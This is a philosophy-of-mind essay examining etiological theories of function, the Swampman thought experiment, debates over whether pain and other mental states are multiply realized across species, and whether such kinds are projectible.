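A robot that holds its damaged arm still may behave just like a person with a burned hand, but the behaviour has a different history. People guard their injuries partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants, while the robot does it because engineers wanted it to. Some philosophers think a thing's history helps determine what kind of thing it is, so two things that are alike in every present respect can belong to different categories.

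### What a heart is for

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are there because they pump, so pumping is their function. The word "because" is a problem, since a heart that has never beaten can't be there because of its own pumping.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, solves this by looking to earlier hearts, which Wright had declined to do. Very roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it meets one of two conditions:

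1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly thanks to the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
2. It is the product of something that had the function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing things of this sort.

A newborn's heart meets condition 1 because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so the genes for hearts went on being copied. Condition 2 covers a can opener that works on a new principle. It copies nothing, but Millikan argues that intentions have functions too, and that the inventor's intention to open cans passes its function on to the can opener. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a biological trait's function more simply, as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Accounts like these are called etiological because they define a thing's function by the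 causes that explain why it exists.

The main attraction of defining kinds by causal history is that it allows for failure. A malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and its function is still to pump. Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function by what it can contribute to the workings of a larger system, so on his definition a heart that can't pump doesn't have that function. His definition also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain, because they do that in the water cycle, although clouds aren't for anything. Resemblance to working examples isn't enough to define a kind either, since, as Millikan points out, a piece of driftwood is not an oar, however much it looks like one.

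Millikan questions the proposal that a malformed heart counts as a heart because hearts generally pump under normal conditions. She asks what makes conditions normal, since being underwater is normal for a shark but not for a mouse. If "normal" means average for mice at present, then throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space would change what Amos is disposed to do under normal conditions, which would now mainly be to explode.

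An etiological account would avoid the "anesthesia by genocide" that troubled Lewis's treatment of the madman. If the madman's state is for guarding injuries because of its history, killing other people would not change that. But whether he is in pain would still depend on what happened to his ancestors, which is outside him.

William Harvey discovered the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, which suggests that the meaning of "function" can't involve natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She intends her definition to be like the discovery that water is H2O, which people could not have made by reflecting on the word "water". Neander thinks it is a mistake to defend the theory by rejecting conceptual analysis, and defends it as an analysis of the concept of function.

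### Kinds held together by copying

Fodor never explained why things with no common physics should obey the same generalizations. Millikan offers an explanation in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) that doesn't rely on the probabilities Loewer added to physics. She distinguishes historical kinds from eternal kinds such as gold, whose samples are alike because they have the same inner structure, regardless of when or where they exist. The members of a historical kind are alike because of links between them. They may be copies of one another or of a common model, or have formed in response to the same continuing environment.

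Her example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The cars came from one set of plans and from the same or similar machines, so the owner of one Valiant could learn from another that the fenders tend to rust before the body does. Similarly, a student can learn where a frog's kidneys are by dissecting one frog. Copying is imperfect and environments change, so generalizations about historical kinds have exceptions.

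Millikan concludes that no single science covers humans, Martians and robots, unless one was copied from another. Suppose that psychologists define pain by a functional role, H. Any Martian in pain then fits H by definition, so a science of pain would have to predict something about Martians beyond H. The human evidence gives no reason to expect such a prediction to hold, because humans and Martians have no shared causal history and any further likeness would be luck. Kim worried instead that the species differ physically. On Millikan's view, Gresham's law can hold for both silver and cigarettes because the hoarders are all human.

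David Papineau and Graham Macdonald suggested that separate lineages may be connected without a common ancestor, because natural selection may have favoured the same result in each. Millikan accepts that this explains why fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with similar motions using different bones and muscles, but she doubts that it gives any reason to expect them to be alike in other ways.

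Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, argues that a shared function gives some reason to expect other shared traits. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because animals need these to catch insects in flight. Papineau calls such a group a functional kind, and admits that its members share far less than members of a species do.

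For the woman who wants less pain, whether an octopus's pain is the same kind of thing as hers depends on which of these two sorts of kind pain is. If pain is a historical kind, the octopus's pain belongs with hers only if both derive from pain in a common ancestor, and that ancestor may not have felt pain. If pain is a functional kind, it is enough that similar selection pressures shaped both. The alien's pain could then belong too, if its recoiling and wound-tending evolved because they protected its ancestors.

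### Davidson's story

Donald Davidson told the Swampman story in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, and moves into his house, and no one can tell it from him. It also seems to write articles on radical interpretation, his theory of how someone could come to understand a completely unfamiliar language.

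Davidson still thought there was a difference. The Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, or anything else, because he has never encountered anything before. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn the word from dealing with houses or with people who talked about them. So Davidson could not see how the Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, formed when randomly moving molecules come together. She denied that it would have beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes, but her reason differed from Davidson's. His was that the Swampman has no past in which he learned things, while hers was mainly that the double has no evolutionary past, without which nothing in its head has a function. A baby has the ancestors but hasn't yet learned much, so it could meet Millikan's requirement without meeting Davidson's. Davidson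 did not mention pain in telling his story.

### Accepting that Swampman has no thoughts

Millikan still defends this verdict in *On Swampkinds* (1996). She first considers whether the dispute is merely verbal. William James described a camping party arguing over whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree trunk as he circled it. The answer depended on what they meant by "go around". Perhaps whether Swampman "thinks" likewise depends on how we choose to use the word.

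Millikan answers that Swampman and an ordinary reader share no kind that a science of psychology could study. The reader and Davidson are both human by descent, and Davidson and Swampman have the same inner structure. But the reader has neither Swampman's structure nor any historical link with him. Millikan grants that one can infer that Swampman probably salivates, since humans generally do, Davidson is human, and Swampman is just like Davidson. But she says the inference works only by way of Davidson, because nothing about humans in general made Swampman the way he is.

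She also argues that the possible swamp people have no natural boundary, since one could pass from any of them to a starfish or the Eiffel Tower by changing one molecule at a time. This objection is weak by itself, because she accepts that historical kinds often have vague boundaries too. A better objection is that the possible swamp people have no common reason for being alike.

Millikan also questions what Swampman's thoughts could be about. Suppose he seems to be thinking of Davidson's wife. His present dispositions would lead him to greet her, but they would also lead him to greet a lookalike from Australia who moved in next door. Millikan finds no principled way to count his reactions to the wife and discount his reactions to the lookalike. Davidson's own thought doesn't raise this problem, because he acquired it from his wife and not from the lookalike.

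Karen Neander also accepted the verdict in a 1996 paper. She pointed out that biologists define a species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers should not change the definition.

### Does a merely imaginary case matter?

Teleosemantics holds that what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, and so on its history. Papineau had been content to dismiss the intuition that Swampman has beliefs because it conflicted with this theory. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), he describes how he came to doubt this defence after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them.

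Papineau first answered that Swampmen might be conscious even without beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think cows are conscious but still eat them. On the usual view, people are protected because they make plans and form relationships, which requires beliefs.

Papineau concluded that people care about the role a state plays, whatever its history. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink a liquid that was just like water but wasn't H2O, and nobody would take this as evidence against the chemical claim that water is H2O. Likewise, teleosemantics claims only that in the actual world the states that play the role of beliefs have a history of selection. Imaginary Swamppeople therefore can't refute it, though large numbers of real ones would. This version of teleosemantics also allows that Swampman would have beliefs.

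This makes the theory easier to defend, but it also makes history less important. If beliefs could exist without selection, then selection is only their usual source, and anyone who wants to know which possible configurations count has to look at functional role instead.

Peter Schulte raised a related objection, that a history of selection doesn't explain what beliefs do now. Swampman's states would do the same things without it. Being H2O, by contrast, explains why water boils and flows as it does. Schulte argued that a history of selection is more like covering 71 per cent of the Earth, which is true of water but isn't what makes it water.

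Papineau (2022) replies that what unites a kind has to explain why the same features occur together in all its members, but need not explain how each member works. The ink on a page explains why one copy of *Moby Dick* looks as it does, but only copying from a common original explains why all the copies start with the same words. Sense organs and the systems that use them have evolved separately many times, and Papineau thinks they are alike because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. He therefore identifies representation with having been selected for fitting behaviour to circumstances, and now says Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

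This is a good reason to group actual animals by their history. It is less clear that it settles what to say about a creature outside the group, since evolution doesn't need to explain the likeness between Davidson and Swampman. Papineau also doesn't return to the question of eating Swamppeople.

Other critics have tried to argue without assuming that Swampman really thinks. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) restates the objection using only real organisms. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (Richmond 2025) compares the story to experiments in which researchers remove part of a system to see whether that part contributed anything. If one laboratory received Davidson and another received Swampman, and neither knew which it had, Richmond expects that they would explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well, with the same methods. If so, those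 explanations do not depend on a history of selection.

That seems right about explaining what a creature can do, but it is less convincing about explaining breakdowns. If Davidson and Swampman each had a stroke, the laboratory studying Davidson could report that part of his brain was no longer doing what it is for. The laboratory studying Swampman could report only that he had lost an ability, unless it used Davidson's brain as the standard.

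### Mapping histories instead of states

If membership in a category depends on causal history, no one can identify all its members by examining their present micro-configurations, however closely. Just after the lightning, Swampman has the same micro-configuration that Davidson had just before it, so a map based only on present micro-configurations must put both in the same categories. If one has thoughts and the other doesn't, the map misclassifies one of them.

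For kinds defined by causal history, the map has to take histories as input rather than present states. Suppose a system has five possible micro-configurations and its history consists of three moments. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible histories, and 25 of them end in any given micro-configuration. A rule about present states has to treat those 25 alike, while a rule about histories can separate them. Such a rule can still be principled. For example, "copied from things that were copied because they pumped blood" settles new cases, given enough information about the past.

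The category is still physical, because List's mapping applies to whole worlds, which can include their pasts. If the laws of physics are deterministic in both directions of time, the exact present state of the entire universe also fixes everything that has happened. Davidson's birth would have left traces somewhere, if only in light still travelling away from Earth, and there would be no such traces for Swampman, who was never born. But this difference isn't detectable in Swampman himself, so a doctor couldn't tell whether his headache was real by examining his head.

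### Three identical pairs

Suppose that a drop of molten metal accidentally cools into a disc that matches a one-euro coin atom for atom. On an etiological account it is not a coin, because no mint made it. But it will buy as much as a real one, since no shopkeeper could tell them apart, and whoever finds it has no reason to value it less. The central bank does have a reason to care about a coin's history, because it controls how many coins there are, and a large number of accidental discs would make everyone's money worth less. Some people also value a coin's past for its own sake. A collector who paid a fortune for a coin struck under Nero would want her money back if she learned that it had formed by accident.

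Suppose a heart forms by chance, identical to one in a healthy donor. Millikan compares such an organ to fool's gold, because it shows every sign of having a purpose but has none. A patient who needs a transplant could hardly object to it for lacking a purpose. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made the same point with silicon implants that restore lost beliefs. In a simplified version that Papineau discusses, a replica of the implant forms overnight from stray molecules in the laboratory, and the surgeon uses it by mistake. Papineau agrees that it would be absurd for the patient to complain.

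History can still be useful evidence. Papineau imagines a bicycle that someone has turned into a spinning wheel. Knowing that it began as a bicycle helps explain its quirks as a spinning wheel, but someone who already knew everything it could do would learn nothing more about its powers from its history. The transplant patient is in a similar position, since the chance heart will do exactly what the donor's would have done.

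In the last pair, Davidson and Swampman each burn a hand. Swampman's brain goes into the same state as Davidson's, and he shouts and asks for ice. Papineau suggests that Swamppeople might be conscious without having beliefs, which would allow Swampman to be in pain. But some philosophers hold that an experience is just a representation, so feeling pain is just representing damage to the body. If they are right, and representation requires a history of selection, then Swampman feels nothing.

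It is easier to doubt one of those two views than to believe the conclusion. The reason for refusing him ice would be that he has no ancestors, and it is hard to see how that affects whether his hand hurts. This is not a proof, since everyone's sense of what pain is like comes from creatures with ancestors. But if the woman refuses him ice and he does feel pain, she has left him to suffer, which is worse than wasting ice on someone who feels nothing.

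The woman with the particle description wants there to be less pain, whoever has it, but Davidson's wife values a particular person with a particular past. She has reason to mourn the man she married even if Swampman suffers and makes plans exactly as Davidson did. Whether a copy could be that man is a separate question.

### Copies made on purpose

An etiological account may treat an upload differently from Swampman, because an upload is not made by chance. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot held at the beginning of the twentieth century that the selection behind a function can be intelligent design as well as natural selection (Garson 2020, *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*). Papineau likewise allows that an implant made by a technician has a selection history "of a sort", through the technician's beliefs and desires. Millikan's condition 1 seems to cover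 an upload too, if its makers copied a brain because of what the brain does. So someone who denies that Swampman has thoughts can consistently hold that an upload has them.

Suppose engineers copy Swampman's heart because they admire how it pumps. Under her condition, the copy has the function of pumping, since it exists because an earlier heart pumped. Swampman's own heart still has no function, although the two are physically identical.

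A copy can inherit a function from the original without belonging to the same category. A forger copies coins because shopkeepers accept them, so a forged coin has the function of being accepted in payment. But it is not legal money, because that depends on who issued it. To tell whether a copy is legal money, the woman would therefore have to know who issued it as well as what it was copied from.

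Identical copies can also be made for different purposes. Two identical robots might each hold an injured arm still, one because its makers wanted to prevent further damage and the other because its makers wanted to upset a cinema audience. On an etiological account, the same internal state is for protection in one robot and for show in the other. If a state's function decided whether it was pain, one robot might be suffering and the other not, even though their internal states were the same. A protective function also wouldn't be enough to make a state pain, since a fuse has the function of protecting a circuit and we don't think it is in pain when it blows.

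## How different the realizers really are

All the views so far start from the claim that a category such as pain has physically different realizers. For decades most philosophers accepted this based on a few examples, most often the octopus. Some critics now think that the differences between realizers are smaller than they look, or have little to do with the mental state. If they are right, the woman with the particle description has an easier task, because a rule about one kind of nervous activity might cover most of the animals she worries about.

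### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think that philosophers have described minds coarsely and brains finely. Putnam treated hunger in humans and octopuses as one mental state, which meant ignoring what each animal eats, how it finds food and when it goes looking. He made no such allowance for their brains. The number of states one finds depends on both choices:

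| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
|---|---|---|
| **Minds described coarsely** | one hunger, one brain state | one hunger, two brain states |
| **Minds described finely** | two hungers, one brain state | two hungers, two brain states |

Putnam's argument depends on describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Bechtel and Mundale say that if we describe both in the same amount of detail, we will usually find one brain state for each mental state.

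They add that neuroscientists already describe brains coarsely, in terms of activity in a brain area rather than the physical-chemical state of the whole brain, which is a philosopher's idea. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaques, largely to understand human vision. Studying macaques for that purpose would be odd if every species saw by a different mechanism.

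Bechtel and Mundale also make a weaker argument. Researchers often average brain scans from different people, and Bechtel and Mundale take the patterns that survive as evidence that brains have a great deal in common. But averaging removes the differences under dispute. An average of a hundred photographs of faces still looks like a face, which shows only that noses are in roughly the same place.

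In *What is “the grain problem”?*, Kenneth Aizawa questions the idea of grain itself. He grants that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series of increasingly specific psychological categories, but he can't see what the matching series for brains would be. Neurons are smaller than brain areas, but describing something smaller isn't the same as describing something more specifically, just as "brick" isn't a more specific term than "house". If we choose the neural description because it matches the mental one, we are bound to find a match.

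Sungsu Kim argued in *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002) that Bechtel and Mundale's comparison of mammals relied on the wrong sort of evidence. Macaques and humans inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we would expect those areas to be similar even if there are many other ways to see. Only traits that evolved separately can test whether other ways exist.

### Differences that matter to the function

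Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), building on Shapiro's point about steel and aluminium corkscrews. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, state four conditions. Roughly, things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. One science puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another science puts them in different kinds.
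3. The features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them.
4. The difference is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the first science's kind.

Condition 3 is the least obvious. A cook groups a waiter's corkscrew with a winged one because both pull corks. A toolmaker separates them because one uses a lever and the other uses wings, which are the very features that enable each to pull corks. Colour fails the condition because it doesn't help to pull corks. The watches in this table come from the two philosophers' summary for the American Philosophical Association, *On Multiple Realization* (2017):

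| Pair | Multiple realization? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digital watch and analogue watch | Yes | They keep time by different mechanisms |
| Two analogue watches, one with a slightly longer minute hand | No | Analogue watches vary that much anyway (condition 4) |
| Digital watch and hourglass | No | An hourglass isn't enough like a watch (condition 1) |
| Red corkscrew and black corkscrew | No | Colour doesn't affect the pulling (condition 3) |

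Polger and Shapiro think several favourite neuroscience examples of multiple realizability fail. In one, experimenters rerouted nerve fibres in developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw worse than normal ferrets, so their vision wasn't quite the same. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions, so the realizer wasn't as different as it seemed. Another example is that people with normal colour vision have slightly different light-sensitive pigments. Polger and Shapiro reply that this is part of the normal variation in colour vision.

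Even the test's inventors have had trouble applying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 2012 paper denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realization. They argued that the two eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. The 2016 book counts the same pair as multiple realization. The verdict seems to depend on how finely one describes seeing, which was Bechtel and Mundale's original complaint.

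Ronald Endicott also objects that the book offers few if any examples of a mental state that is identical to a brain state. Casting doubt on multiple realization doesn't establish such an identity. Polger and Shapiro's conclusion is modest, though. They expect some psychological kinds to be neural kinds and others to have several realizers. They also allow that a psychological kind could be identical to a neural kind that itself has several molecular realizers.

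This last possibility matters to the woman because her description is in terms of particles. Even if pain in all mammals turned out to be a single kind of neural activity, countless arrangements of particles would count as that activity, and she would need a rule for recognizing them. That rule would probably be easier to write than a rule for pain, since we know much more about what makes something a firing neuron.

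### Variation within one species

Aizawa and Gillett argue that multiple realization occurs even within a single species. They claim that many instances of the same human psychological property have different neural realizers, sometimes within the same person.

Their main evidence comes from V1, a visual area of the cortex, in macaques, cats and mice. Neurons there respond to lines at particular angles, and the layout of neurons that respond to different angles varies from animal to animal. In normal macaques, the stripes of cortex that serve each eye also vary in size. Even in one adult animal, the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals change in length and width within days, and a small percentage appear or disappear over months.

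Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists have not yet linked such variations to what the neurons can do, or to any particular psychological property, so the variations might make no difference to either. Most of the V1 evidence also concerns quantities, such as the size of a stripe or the length of a spine, rather than kinds of mechanism.

Carrie Figdor points to larger differences. Brain scans sometimes show different areas active in different people during the same task, or in one person on different occasions, and she argues that some of these cases are multiple realization. They are better candidates than the spines because whole areas differ. But two people can also perform one task by different mental steps. One may remember a phone number by its sound and the other by the pattern on the keypad, so their psychological processes differ too. Language can move to the right hemisphere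 after an injury to the left, but functions that recover this way are usually worse than before, so they may not be the same functions either.

Much of this disagreement is about how different two states must be to count as distinct realizers. The woman can avoid that question by asking whether a rule written for one brain will fit the next. A rule about individual spines won't fit even the same macaque a month later, but a rule about activity in V1 probably will.

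### Twenty million model circuits

In 2000, Shapiro posed a dilemma for defenders of multiple realization. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter to their function, he argued, they are not really distinct. If they share few, hardly any interesting generalization will be true of both. Aizawa replies that differences can compensate for one another. On a seesaw, for example, a 30-kilogram child sitting two metres from the pivot has the same turning effect as a 20-kilogram child sitting three metres from it, because 30 × 2 = 20 × 3. The children differ in both weight and distance, the two properties that determine the turning effect.

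But the two seesaws are still the same kind of mechanism, because they have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in their parameters, the quantities that describe those parts. The same issue arises with the best-known evidence that different neural circuits can do the same job.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomach nervous system of lobsters. Their model has three neurons that fire in bursts, one after another, and are connected by seven synapses. They tried five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, ranging from zero to a strength that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. They simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000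 combinations.

The neurons fired in the right order with the right overlaps in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent. The researchers then took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. They kept only circuits within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2 per cent of all the circuits.

These circuits varied widely. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among 534 circuits whose rhythms differed from a chosen one by less than 10 per cent on every feature, most synapses varied over the full range.

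So we can't infer a circuit's settings from its rhythm, but we can infer much more about the kind of mechanism, since all the models have the same three types of neuron and the same plan of connections. Polger and Shapiro could compare the circuits to watches with hands of different lengths. A few cases are harder to classify, though, because a large enough change in quantity can remove a part. A synapse with zero strength is a missing connection, and two of the six versions of the third neuron lack a slow calcium current that the other four have.

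One way to decide whether two circuits are the same kind is to ask whether small adjustments could turn one into the other without ever losing the rhythm. If they could, it is natural to regard the circuits as one mechanism with adjustable settings. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) reports that researchers have shown working settings of single neurons to be connected in this way, and examines whether the same is true of a whole circuit.

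Prinz and colleagues call their models semi-realistic. The models leave out two types of neuron, and the researchers tested them under only one set of conditions. A real circuit also has to respond properly to chemicals that alter its rhythm, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement might rule out many of the successful models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Measurements do suggest that real neurons vary a good deal, because the same identifiable neuron can have several times as much of a given current in one animal as in another.

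Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks condition 4 of the corkscrew test would probably exclude many cases like this, in which a biological system keeps working although its parts have changed. She suspects the test misses something interesting about living things. She may be right, but a system that keeps working while its settings change is a problem only for identity theorists who define neural kinds by exact settings.

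### Birds without a neocortex

Birds and humans have similar hearing, but birds lack a neocortex, the layered sheet in which mammals process sound. They use a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge, whose neurons form clusters. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is a case of multiple realization, citing the neuroscientist Harvey Karten's finding that the neurons in both structures look alike and connect in nearly the same way. If the working parts are neurons and their connections, it doesn't matter whether they lie in layers or clusters. Polger and Shapiro also provisionally accept evidence that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

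That last point now looks doubtful. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how these circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a second combines them and a third sends the results elsewhere. To find out when each group formed, the researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks dividing cells. In the chick's ridge the receiving neurons form first, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain.

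The team then compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, matched well between chick and mouse. Among the excitatory neurons that form early, only one chick group resembled any of the mouse groups. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged.

This conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit would keep its way of developing, which not everyone in the field accepts. A second comparison, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to analyse the stretches of DNA that control genes and also found the inhibitory cells to be very similar.

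Circuits that evolved separately can still be the same kind of mechanism. By Sungsu Kim's standard, the case has become better evidence for Polger and Shapiro. If the circuit evolved twice, that is some reason to think there are not many ways to process sound, whereas a similarity that birds and mammals had inherited would tell us little about other ways. The excitatory neurons do seem to differ in type, but condition 3 requires a difference that affects how the circuit handles sound, and nobody has shown whether this one does.

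Another region of the bird brain, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is a better candidate for a difference in kind. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, explain that birds do have layers and columns in their sensory areas, so the old contrast with mammals was too sharp. But the nidopallium caudolaterale has no layers, although it does much the same work as the layered prefrontal cortex in mammals. In one experiment, crows learned to report whether they had seen a stimulus, which was sometimes so faint that they noticed it only about half the time. The activity of neurons in this region matched the crow's report, whether or not a stimulus had appeared.

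Here two different architectures do the same sort of work. Maldarelli and Güntürkün point out, however, that both regions are hubs with similar connections to the rest of the brain, and they suspect that this matters more for consciousness than layers do. If they are right, the difference in architecture is real but irrelevant to consciousness.

### What convergence can show

Rosenberg (2001) argues that natural selection makes multiple realization ubiquitous, which seems plausible because selection favours useful effects however an animal produces them. Putnam, though, had conceded that parallel evolution might produce the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals. Mark Couch replies that these eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, but that they also respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. The physical differences therefore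 come with functional ones, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect when structure and function are both described in fine detail.

Bird intelligence is a more striking example. Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams and perform about as well on cognitive tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) lists four "hard-to-replace" features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately: many neurons in the areas that combine information, a region like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those areas, and similar activity during working memory. These features are fairly broad, so they reveal little about detailed mechanisms, but they are evidence against the idea that almost any structure could support such intelligence.

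However, two lineages are a small sample, and both inherited a brain made of neurons from their last common ancestor, which lived about 324 million years ago.

Some parts of the machinery are much older. John Bickle emphasizes a chain of molecules that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all need to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Altering a single protein in the chain can block lasting memories while leaving short-term memory intact. Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves differ between species. Two systems can also share a component without sharing a mechanism, just as the same model of switch can control a lamp in one house and a fan in another. Bees and humans may share this chain and still store memories in very different structures.

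### Findings that would help, and creatures nobody can examine

The most useful experiments would interfere with the realizers as well as compare them. For example, researchers could silence the corresponding neurons in a bird and a mouse that perform equally well on a detailed hearing test. If both animals then fail in the same way, that supports Polger and Shapiro. If only the mouse fails, because the bird relies on a different arrangement, that supports Aizawa and Gillett. For the lobster circuit, researchers would have to measure many of the settings in each of many animals, then check whether animals with very different settings still keep the same rhythm when the temperature or chemical conditions change.

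Before researchers can compare the mechanisms of pain in different animals, they have to establish that the animals feel pain, as experiments on octopuses aim to do. Evidence that birds and mammals share one kind of mechanism for hearing is only weak evidence that pain has one kind of mechanism.

No survey of animals could prove that pain is a brain state, because even a merely possible exception, such as Madeleine with her Q-fibres, would refute the identity. Polger and Shapiro answer that claims about what is possible need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be widespread multiple realization among actual creatures, which they don't find. They are right that imagining a silicon brain in pain does not show that there could be one. But the absence of variety on Earth is weak evidence that variety is impossible, because all the brains in these studies consist of neurons and evolution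 had no opportunity to produce anything like an upload.

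## Whether findings carry over from one realizer to another

Suppose an alien feels pain, but the realizer is quite unlike the human one. Psychologists may know that people who get sharp pains at unpredictable moments become anxious. If pain is projectible, that finding is some evidence about the alien, and a doctor who wants to help it has somewhere to start. Otherwise, she knows only what she can observe in the alien itself.

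### Grue

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past cases don't by themselves tell us what to expect of the next one. Call a thing grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The same stones therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after 2100 are blue. (No stone has to change colour. An emerald examined in 2099 is green, and still grue, in 2101.)

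Goodman answered the objection that "grue" mentions a date by introducing a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen", and could object that our word is the one that mentions a date. Goodman's solution was to trust the words that people have already used in many successful predictions. That favours "green" over "grue", but it also favours "jade", which people used long before anyone learned that it covers two minerals.

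### A million green stones

Kim imagines that people accept the claim that jade is green because they have seen millions of green samples and none of any other colour. They then discover that every sample was jadeite. The claim amounts to two, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green, and the observations support only the first. It would therefore be a mistake to go on treating "jade is green" as well confirmed.

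The claim about jade's colour might still be true, and we might even use it to infer correctly what colour a given pebble would be if it were jade. But observing some jade would not be evidence about the rest. Similarly, I can check that all the coins in my pocket are copper only by looking at every coin.

Kim turns this into a general argument about disjunctions, and Block illustrates it with two diseases. Suppose ibuprofen has helped all 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis who have tried it.

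1. These cases strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis.
2. Everyone with arthritis has "arthritis or lupus". If that category is projectible, the same cases strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus.
3. This implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.
4. Whatever a well-confirmed claim implies is also well confirmed.
5. So the cases strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although none of the 50,000 patients need have had it.

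The conclusion is absurd, and Kim blames the assumption in step 2. If every disjunction were projectible, we could confirm "all H are G" for any H by observing only F's.

The word "well" in step 4 is essential. Suppose that "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green" are independent and each have a probability of 0.5, so that "jade is green", which combines them, has a probability of 0.25. If a million green pieces of jadeite raise the probability of the first claim to 0.99, the probability of the combined claim rises to 0.495. The evidence has then supported "jade is green" without supporting "nephrite is green" at all. But for "jade is green" to be well supported, with a probability of, say, 0.95, each half would have to be at least that probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that omits "well", which makes its step 4 false.

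A critic could object that any category can be written as a disjunction. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet nobody concludes that "emeralds are green" is two unrelated claims. Kim answers that disjunctive wording is harmless when the members are alike in the relevant way, as we believe African and other emeralds are, and is a problem only when they are too different.

This answer is reasonable, but it limits the argument. The argument doesn't establish whether a disjunction joins things that are alike, so anyone who applies it to pain must first show that pain's realizers are more like jadeite and nephrite than like African and other emeralds.

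### Is pain like jade?

Kim thinks mental states are like jade, which can be either jadeite or nephrite. Chemists distinguish these minerals because a mineral's microscopic structure determines and explains many of its other properties. Kim's Physical Realization Thesis treats mental states the same way. If sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans, that is because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so we should not expect the same of Martians just because it is true of us. He adds that the possible realizers of pain, as philosophers describe them, are "far more motley" than the two minerals.

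Gene Witmer argues in the opposite direction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We plainly have good reason to believe generalizations about pain on the basis of past cases. So if pain and the list of its realizers are projectible together or not at all, the list must be projectible too. Witmer points to other categories whose members share only some abstract relation, such as papers written after brainstorming or products of the same company. Even if a company makes both kettles and umbrellas, one can learn that its products tend to break. That seems right, but our confidence about pain comes from cases in people and familiar animals, which leave open whether it should extend to Martians.

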